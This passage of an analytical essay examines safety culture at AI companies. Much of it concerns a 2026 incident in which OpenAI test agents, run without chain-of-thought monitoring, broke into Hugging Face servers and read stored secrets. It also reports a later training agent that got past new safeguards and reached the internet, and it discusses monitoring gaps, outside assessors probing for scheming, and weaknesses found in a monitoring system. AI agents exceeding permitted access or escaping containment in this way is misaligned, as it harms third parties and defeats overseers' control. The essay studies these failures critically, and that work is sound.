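OpenAI had a good reason to switch off some protections, because the test was meant to measure the most a model could do, and a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it can. But OpenAI also did not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and alerts staff to dangerous plans. The test did not require OpenAI to leave this software off, since reading the reasoning should not lower a model's score. OpenAI estimated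 in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The employees who asked for more monitoring

Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to complain that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times article of 29 September 2026 (reprinted in full by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*). The executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no protections in response.

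If the report is accurate, it is better evidence of pressure to finish than anything in the official record on Uber, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason and did not say that the danger was imaginary or that monitoring would not work. The employees were also right about the gap, since by OpenAI's own account the monitoring software was not running when the agents attacked.

The article has limits as evidence. The New York Times saw messages containing the warnings, but the article gives no source for the executives' answer. It also doesn't name the employees or specify which tests they were worried about. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article discloses.

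The model that did most of the damage had no release date, and OpenAI describes it as a research prototype that it never intended to release. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the break-in but did not lead it. Executives may have refused to slow down any testing because they needed the same staff and computers for coming launches, but nobody has published evidence of this. The article therefore supports the claim that release dates led executives to turn down a request for more monitoring, but it doesn't establish that a release date caused the break-in.

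The executives may also have thought that working quickly made the models safer, since OpenAI runs hacking tests partly to decide what safeguards a model will need once the public can use it. But that argument holds only if the release date is fixed, and they could have kept the tests, added the monitoring and released the models later.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He said it was still improving its security and recognised "a need to move faster". The article quotes no denial of the exchange with the two employees.

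Outside researchers who reported flaws to OpenAI also had trouble getting the company to listen. In July a security company called Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of information security replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September a non-profit group reported a flaw that exposed people's private chats on a compromised device. The report went unaddressed until one of the group's researchers contacted friends at OpenAI. Neither flaw was obviously connected to a launch, so a deadline is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Joshua Saxe, an executive at another security company, said OpenAI had grown very fast and was more interested in beating competitors than in securing its systems. Inexperience may be part of the explanation, as at Uber, but at OpenAI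 somebody had asked for the missing protection.

No one outside OpenAI has published an investigation of why its staff let the tests continue. Wijk and colleagues examined what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, mostly from 7 July onwards. Their work did not cover the sightings in May or how the company responded.

### Who was harmed by the break-in

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data or how its products worked.

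The known victims were therefore companies and the owners of the accounts and data involved. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, just as Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part in Uber's. The harm was much less serious than her death, and the break-in belongs among these cases mainly because of the risk to people. OpenAI did not choose where the agents went, so it could not have been sure that they would avoid computers on which people's safety depends. The company called the incident a "warning shot". In August the Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents.

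### Exit agreements and the price of criticism

The two employees in the New York Times article objected in private. OpenAI had once made it very expensive for former employees to object in public. From at least 2019, it required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which was often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

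Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox exposed the agreements that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. He also said the company had never taken anyone's equity back. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise.

The agreements are unusually direct evidence of a career incentive. Most evidence of such incentives comes from what people said after something had gone wrong, but the company had put the reward for silence in writing years earlier. The agreements could also have isolated the remaining staff by keeping them from hearing why their colleagues had left, just as Robert Wilson never heard Rotblat's reasons for leaving.

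Even so, the agreements explain little about the later episodes. OpenAI dropped them a year before the faulty update, and they did not stop current employees from complaining to their managers or silence everyone who left. Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend, criticized the company publicly just before the agreements became public. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his criticism the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Fortune later reported that his team had never received the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it.

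Equity can also influence people who stay, because a successful launch may make their stake more valuable. No published evidence shows that this motive changed a safety decision, as is also true of James Wilson's shares in Genovo.

### Three dismissals

In September 2026 OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI suspected them of leaking secrets about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher and one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack. A week later it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives both sides' accounts.

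All three had been raising concerns about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand or control. If a model stops writing out its reasoning, monitoring software has less to read. Balesni had drafted a proposal for AI companies to agree not to build such models. He says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI gave him permission to discuss it. Korbak had argued internally that the outside investigators of the July attack needed more access.

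OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking "clear policies for handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages they had exchanged with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. OpenAI says it had not approved the app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

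The company told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly getting into an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but the article does not report what the problem was. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

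Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and on 1 September the news site The Information had published a story about a technique in its latest model. OpenAI's research leaders say they agree that it should remain possible to monitor models, which makes it less likely that the company dismissed anyone just for holding that view. But all three had pushed for more cooperation with outsiders on safety, and OpenAI dismissed them over their contact with an outsider or their handling of internal email.

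The dismissals may discourage warnings even if they were justified. Korbak says that colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to people outside the company. He has an interest in saying so, but employees who can't tell which conversation got a colleague fired would have good reason to avoid all of them. The company could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell outside investigators, which Korbak has asked for.

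### Robinson on trial and error

On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years. He helped write the company's policy on severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express, he complained that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

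Robinson objected mainly to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

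Unlike James Wilson, who believed that his virus was safe enough, OpenAI's leaders say openly that their technology is dangerous. Robinson says they are confident that they can fix whatever goes wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him attributing this attitude to the habits of people who have succeeded through "extreme confidence".

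The faulty update gives some support to trial and error. Laboratory tests had missed the fault, the public found it within days, and OpenAI withdrew the model. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also learned much of what they know about safety from accidents. But the method depends on being able to undo the error. Restoring an earlier version of a chatbot doesn't retrieve code that a company's agents have already copied from someone else's servers, or reverse what a user did on bad advice. Robinson's case is strongest for systems that could cause large-scale harm before anyone has time to switch them off.

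He was well placed to know how OpenAI prepared its launches, and he shares some responsibility for them. Nobody has checked his claims against the company's records, and someone writing about a whole culture will tend to emphasise the examples that fit. But he describes the same hurry as the two anonymous employees, and does so under his own name. He also said that things moved too fast at the company for him to change its thinking from the inside.

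### The pauses and the withheld model

OpenAI told Robinson that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it has done both. After the July break-in, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also moved staff to security work and began to require monitoring for tests like the ones that had gone wrong. The company says these measures significantly set back its research. It also published a long technical report in which it acknowledges missed warnings and lets readers see who failed to act on them. Neither the Karolinska Institute nor Penn took comparable steps as quickly.

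OpenAI resumed the large training run on 28 August and began releasing a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. The company then announced a broader pause in training and testing its most capable models, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational Chinese paraphrase of Robinson's essay, says two and a half hours passed between the alarm and somebody stopping the run. In August OpenAI had told its staff to pause an activity within 30 minutes of the most severe kind of alert unless they could show that the alert was false. If the paraphrase is right and the alarm was of that kind, staff missed the new limit by two hours.

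On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that the company always puts its schedule first. OpenAI took its staff's advice and gave up a launch planned for October, even though the model was almost ready and rivals were releasing their own models.

Circumstances had changed, however, since executives rejected the request for more monitoring. The public knew about the July attack, state officials were investigating, and the new safeguards had just failed. The researchers also had test results showing that the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given, while the testers in April 2025 had only a feeling. Either the publicity or the better evidence could explain why OpenAI listened this time. The pauses in July and September are easier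 to interpret because they came after the agents had escaped, and stopping to repair safeguards after a failure is part of the trial and error that Robinson objected to.

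## How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Nobody can judge other AI companies from OpenAI's two worst episodes. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that the companies building advanced AI are predisposed to drift towards failure, even when the people in them follow the rules and mean well.

### Four mechanisms from three disasters

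Barkett and colleagues compare AI companies with NASA before the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island nuclear power station before its partial meltdown in 1979, and Boeing before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They describe four mechanisms. Under production pressure, people who want to wait must prove that going ahead is dangerous, when those who want to go ahead should have to prove that it is safe. False assurance from past success means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. Structural secrecy means that dividing work among teams and layers of management is enough to keep warnings from the people who could act on them. Oversight weakens when a regulator comes to trust an industry and lets it check itself.

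Production pressure combines career incentives with the pressure to finish. False assurance feeds optimism about results, and structural secrecy is isolation inside an organisation.

At Three Mile Island, operators had spent years dealing with small faults informally, without reporting or analysing them. When a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and nobody in the control room could work out what was happening inside the reactor. To compete with Airbus, Boeing modified an old aircraft because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new one. It added software that could push the plane's nose down, then made the software more powerful in steps, judging each one acceptable. The final version relied on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, whose managers overruled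 the agency's own engineers.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies race one another, and that people treat good test scores and uneventful releases as proof of safety. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the managers who decide on a release. The companies also write, run and enforce the tests that are supposed to restrain them, much as Boeing did.

The point about self-checking is the best supported, because the companies publish their safety policies and anyone can see who enforces them. The evidence for production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues claim that the burden of proof has shifted as it did at NASA, citing a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and two papers on competition and cooperation between developers. These are mostly arguments about how a race would affect companies, not observations of a company deciding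 whether to release a model. The New York Times report that OpenAI executives turned down a request for more monitoring is more direct evidence for the claim, but OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it.

The historical cases also fit explanations other than gradual drift that nobody notices, such as deception. In 2021 Boeing admitted to the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the software, although a jury later acquitted one of them. There was so little oversight of AI companies to begin with that it has hardly weakened, and missing rules explain the lack of oversight better than drift does.

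Barkett and colleagues admit several limits to the comparison. The full record of such a drift exists only after a disaster, so they can offer no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but both would also happen in organisations that were learning under difficult conditions. Engineers could inspect a worn O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. The AI field is also much more aware of its dangers than NASA or Boeing was.

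The most serious gap is that Barkett and colleagues did not compare their three cases with organisations that avoided failure. They chose the cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say that the cases show how the mechanisms work, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries. But the review covered studies that applied the idea of normalized deviance, so it was likely to find those dynamics. If nearly every organisation has these mechanisms, finding them in an AI company is only weak evidence that a disaster will follow.

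### Organisations that stayed reliable

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) partly fills this gap. It draws on many of the same disasters but also discusses organisations that have stayed safe with unreliable equipment. Researchers call these high-reliability organisations, and aircraft carriers are a standard example. Staff in these organisations investigate even small irregularities, and junior people can sometimes overrule senior ones when safety requires it.

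Kroll and colleagues also give an example from the technology industry. Engineers who keep large internet services running use an "error budget", an agreed amount of failure. If a service should be available 99.9 per cent of the time, it may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once it has been down for longer than that, the company holds back new features. Executives can usually overrule the engineers, but must explain why in a written review afterwards. These companies face the same commercial pressure as everybody else, but they have delayed launches because they had agreed on the limit in advance. The doctors in Jesse Gelsinger's trial had a similar rule about liver reactions, but negotiated an exception each time a participant reached the limit.

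The example has its limits. A company has a business reason to respect the budget when it loses customers because its own service fails, but less reason when the damage falls on strangers. One of the four authors works at Google, which developed the method. Neither successful organisations nor disasters can provide a failure rate when they are chosen with hindsight.

Barkett and colleagues fear a failure so large that nobody could learn from it, whereas Kroll and colleagues reject the idea of AI as an existential risk because they think it draws attention from the harm that systems do now. They cite a program that hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the past cost of patients' treatment to estimate how ill they were, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, on whom less had been spent for the same conditions. But one can take this harm seriously without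 dismissing the larger danger, since an organisation that ignores small warnings about today's systems will probably ignore similar warnings about more powerful ones.

Kroll and colleagues also describe hurry as permanent, so the pressure to finish should affect AI staff differently from the scientists at Los Alamos, who organised politically within weeks of the end of the war. If one product launch follows another without a break, as David Robinson complained of OpenAI, staff may never get the time to reconsider. The problem extends beyond the largest companies. Malone-Gawu (2025), in *Beyond the Algorithm*, interviewed nine people who build or govern AI systems and found that organisations put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection. However, nine interviews about bias in AI are thin evidence about frontier companies.

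### Talking openly about the danger

Officials hid the plutonium injections from the survivors for decades. In contrast, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. This makes it much easier for employees to raise the subject and for outsiders to demand precautions.

But a person can know about a danger and carry on. He Jiankui called the creation of gene-edited babies irresponsible only weeks before he applied to create them. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, wrote while working there that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. He may well have taken the job to reduce that risk. People who warn about a danger in general can also miss a particular case of it. AI researchers had discussed runaway agents for years,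 yet OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after its agents set off an alert.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had just left Google when the New York Times reported on him in May 2023. According to the newspaper, he used to answer questions about working on a dangerous technology by paraphrasing Oppenheimer's remark about problems that are "technically sweet", but had stopped. He told the newspaper that he had once thought AI more capable than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer did. Technical sweetness may therefore have been enough reason for him to do the work only while the danger seemed remote. By Oppenheimer's account, in contrast, his objections to the hydrogen bomb weakened as the weapon became more practical.

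In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to control the pace of AI development. Jasmine Wang, a signer quoted in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of the staff at frontier AI companies. Unlike Leo Szilard, whose petition officials kept secret, the AI employees could address the public directly.

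It is harder to know what the other 90 per cent think. Some may disagree with the petition, and others may fear for their jobs. The signers asked the government to slow everybody down, rather than asking their own employers to stop. Many of them presumably thought that one company stopping alone would achieve little.

AI researchers can also leave more easily than Joseph Rotblat could. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete fiercely for leading experts, who do move when they think their employer isn't serious about safety. The threat of losing them gives managers a reason to listen. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight recent departures of people known for concern about AI safety, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks. A resignation can also alert the public. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the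 company's commitment to safety* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings caught lawmakers' attention.

When employees leave an AI company over safety concerns, it loses the people most likely to object, so it may become less careful with each departure. Their departures may also intensify competition between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, and it is now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

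### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton gave the New York Times another reason for his work. "I console myself with the normal excuse," he said. "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." AI companies have a stronger version of this excuse. They say powerful AI is coming anyway, and if careful developers stop, less careful ones will build it first and decide how safe it is.

The Manhattan Project began with the same argument, but captured German papers later showed that the fear of a German bomb was mistaken. AI companies have much better evidence that their rivals exist, since those rivals sell their models to the public.

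But a rival's existence doesn't prove that the rival is worse. Every AI company can make this argument about the others, and they can't all be the most careful. The argument may also help cause the race it describes. The Manhattan Project was secret, so its progress could not push Germany to work faster, whereas AI companies announce their advances, which gives their competitors a reason to hurry.

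People may use even a sound version of the argument to justify more than it supports. It might justify training a powerful model, but not testing the model without monitoring software, unless waiting to install the software would make the company lose its lead. The argument also implies that a company should want limits that apply to everyone. Some executives have called for such limits, which is evidence that they are sincere, though a company that is ahead might also gain from a slowdown.

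Anthropic's pledge to pause training is an example of a safety promise coming under competitive pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company promised to hold back more capable models until it had strong enough safeguards, and to pause training if necessary. It dropped this pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace.

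This change has some merit. A promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and may mislead a government into thinking that no law is necessary. Anthropic also began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, which outsiders could criticise. But the pledge no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is strongest and the pledge is most needed. Anthropic also made it easier for its rivals to abandon their own promises.

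Barkett and colleagues propose a test for whether such revisions reflect learning or drift. A company that is learning would change its policy when it discovers something about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen it in response to competitors. By this test the February change looks like drift, because the new condition depends on how close the competitors are. An earlier revision is harder to classify. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released a model under its third level of safety precautions without first fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do. The company replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that it had changed its system in October 2024.

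The test may be too simple, though, because Vaughan's engineers did not notice how far their standards had moved, whereas Anthropic announced the February change and gave reasons for it. The company's reasoning resembles that of wartime, when people accept a known danger because they fear an enemy more.

### Why the rules on research subjects reach so little of AI

The rules that followed Tuskegee protect research subjects, but in the United States they apply mainly to research the federal government funds or conducts, and to trials of drugs and medical devices. A company that tries a new chatbot on its customers usually does not need approval from an ethics review board. In 2012 Facebook studied the emotions of 689,003 users by altering what they saw. Cornell University, whose researchers helped with the study, decided that its board did not need to review it because Facebook had run the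 experiment for its own purposes.

Even if ethics boards reviewed AI development, under the American rules they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as a risk of the research. A board could therefore consider whether a chatbot might distress its testers, but not whether the finished system might endanger the public. Requiring participants' consent doesn't protect bystanders such as Hugging Face either.

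An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich shows how weak such protection can be even inside a university. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they secretly tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers' accounts posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models. Some comments claimed to come from invented people, such as a male rape survivor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For one group of comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them.

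Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. They had not asked anybody for consent, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. They nevertheless told the models that the users had given informed consent, presumably so the models would not refuse.

A university ethics committee had considered the plan in April 2024 and, according to the university, called the study exceptionally challenging. It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the forum's rules. The committee could only advise, because Switzerland's law on human research covers studies of disease and the human body, not of political persuasion. The forum's moderators said the researchers later switched to personalised arguments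 without consulting the committee again.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after collecting their data. When the moderators made it public on 26 April 2025, users were furious, and Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to block publication, since it considered the findings important and the risks minimal. Within days the researchers apologised and decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews.

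Nobody is known to have suffered lasting harm. The researchers argued that they could not have tested persuasion realistically if people had known about it, and that the public needed to know how persuasive AI had become. Both claims may be true, but the researchers decided for thousands of strangers that the knowledge was worth deceiving them for. A less realistic test was available, since OpenAI had already measured its models' persuasiveness with posts copied from the same forum, without writing to anyone on it. Here, a company with no duty to consult an ethics committee treated the forum's users better than the university did.

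### Whistleblower law and required audits

Whistleblower protection counters isolation and career incentives by letting an employee warn outsiders without losing her job. In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees complained that such protection was missing and that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksander Madry*.

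A California law in force since January 2026 partly addresses this complaint. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They must also reasonably believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

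An employee who complained that nobody was monitoring OpenAI's tests might meet this standard, depending on her job and how dangerous she could show the agents to be. The law does not protect somebody who takes the same concern to an outside research group. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

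State officials can also put pressure on a company's leaders. When California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to become a more conventional company, they obtained 20 concessions. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, to benefit humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. This forbids them to weigh profit against safety, but an outsider would find it hard to prove that a director had done so. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's claim that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and speed before safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

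Audits counter optimism about results, because an auditor hasn't promised anyone that the product will work. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the most powerful models, and the later law doesn't require them. The European Union's code of practice for general AI models calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code doesn't specify what "appropriate" means, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time.

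There is also no settled standard for a good audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, an organisation that a former OpenAI policy researcher launched in January 2026, has proposed four levels of assurance. Outside checks may be rare even in published safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent check of its main claim, though this was a pilot study and Navaie rated the papers alone.

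Companies can refuse a voluntary check. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Making audits compulsory would not be enough, because auditors also need to be able to look for what a company has not told them. The researchers in Jesse Gelsinger's trial had to report to review boards and still withheld the liver reactions from them.

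### Assessors inside the companies

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside assessors work inside their companies with access like an employee's. The investigation of the break-in had shown why this was needed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, although they considered the agents' judgement much worse than human researchers'. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

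Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic has given up most of that control over what METR publishes, but it has not done so for every assessor.

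OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table draws on Reuters and on two accounts of OpenAI's terms, one by Zvi and one in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Assessor and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings without approval; Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can dispute this publicly |
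| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
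| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI gives Apollo's six assessors much less access than an employee has. They will stay for four months and may talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. They cannot read the company's internal messages. These restrictions preserve much of the isolation that the programme is supposed to reduce. In May 2026 the people who had seen agents breaking the rules were in one team, and an assessor limited to approved contacts might never have met them.

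Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may remove confidential information but may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. This protects unfavourable findings, although readers have to trust Apollo's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

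OpenAI says no standards yet exist for such assessments, it expects to deepen them, and assessors can ask to meet more of its staff. Short trials are a reasonable start, and trade secrets are a legitimate concern. But Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Zvi points out that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The failures before the Hugging Face break-in were partly of this kind, since staff saw warning signs and let the tests continue.

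Assessors can be useful even without full access. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. The claim could still have been true, but METR had publicly contradicted Anthropic, which nevertheless gave it more access five months later. In October, METR (2026) announced that one of its employees and a researcher from another organisation had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's staff had either missed these or not fixed them.

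The assessors do less to counter the pressure to finish. The reported terms cover what they may see and publish, but not whether they may stop a training run or delay a release. An unfavourable report published after a launch can embarrass the company, but it can't protect people who have already used the product. The assessors also face a deadline themselves, because they must finish before the company moves on to another model.

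Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a bank does not choose its inspectors or negotiate what they may examine. METR's access depends on an invitation from the company it assesses, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism if it hopes to be invited back.
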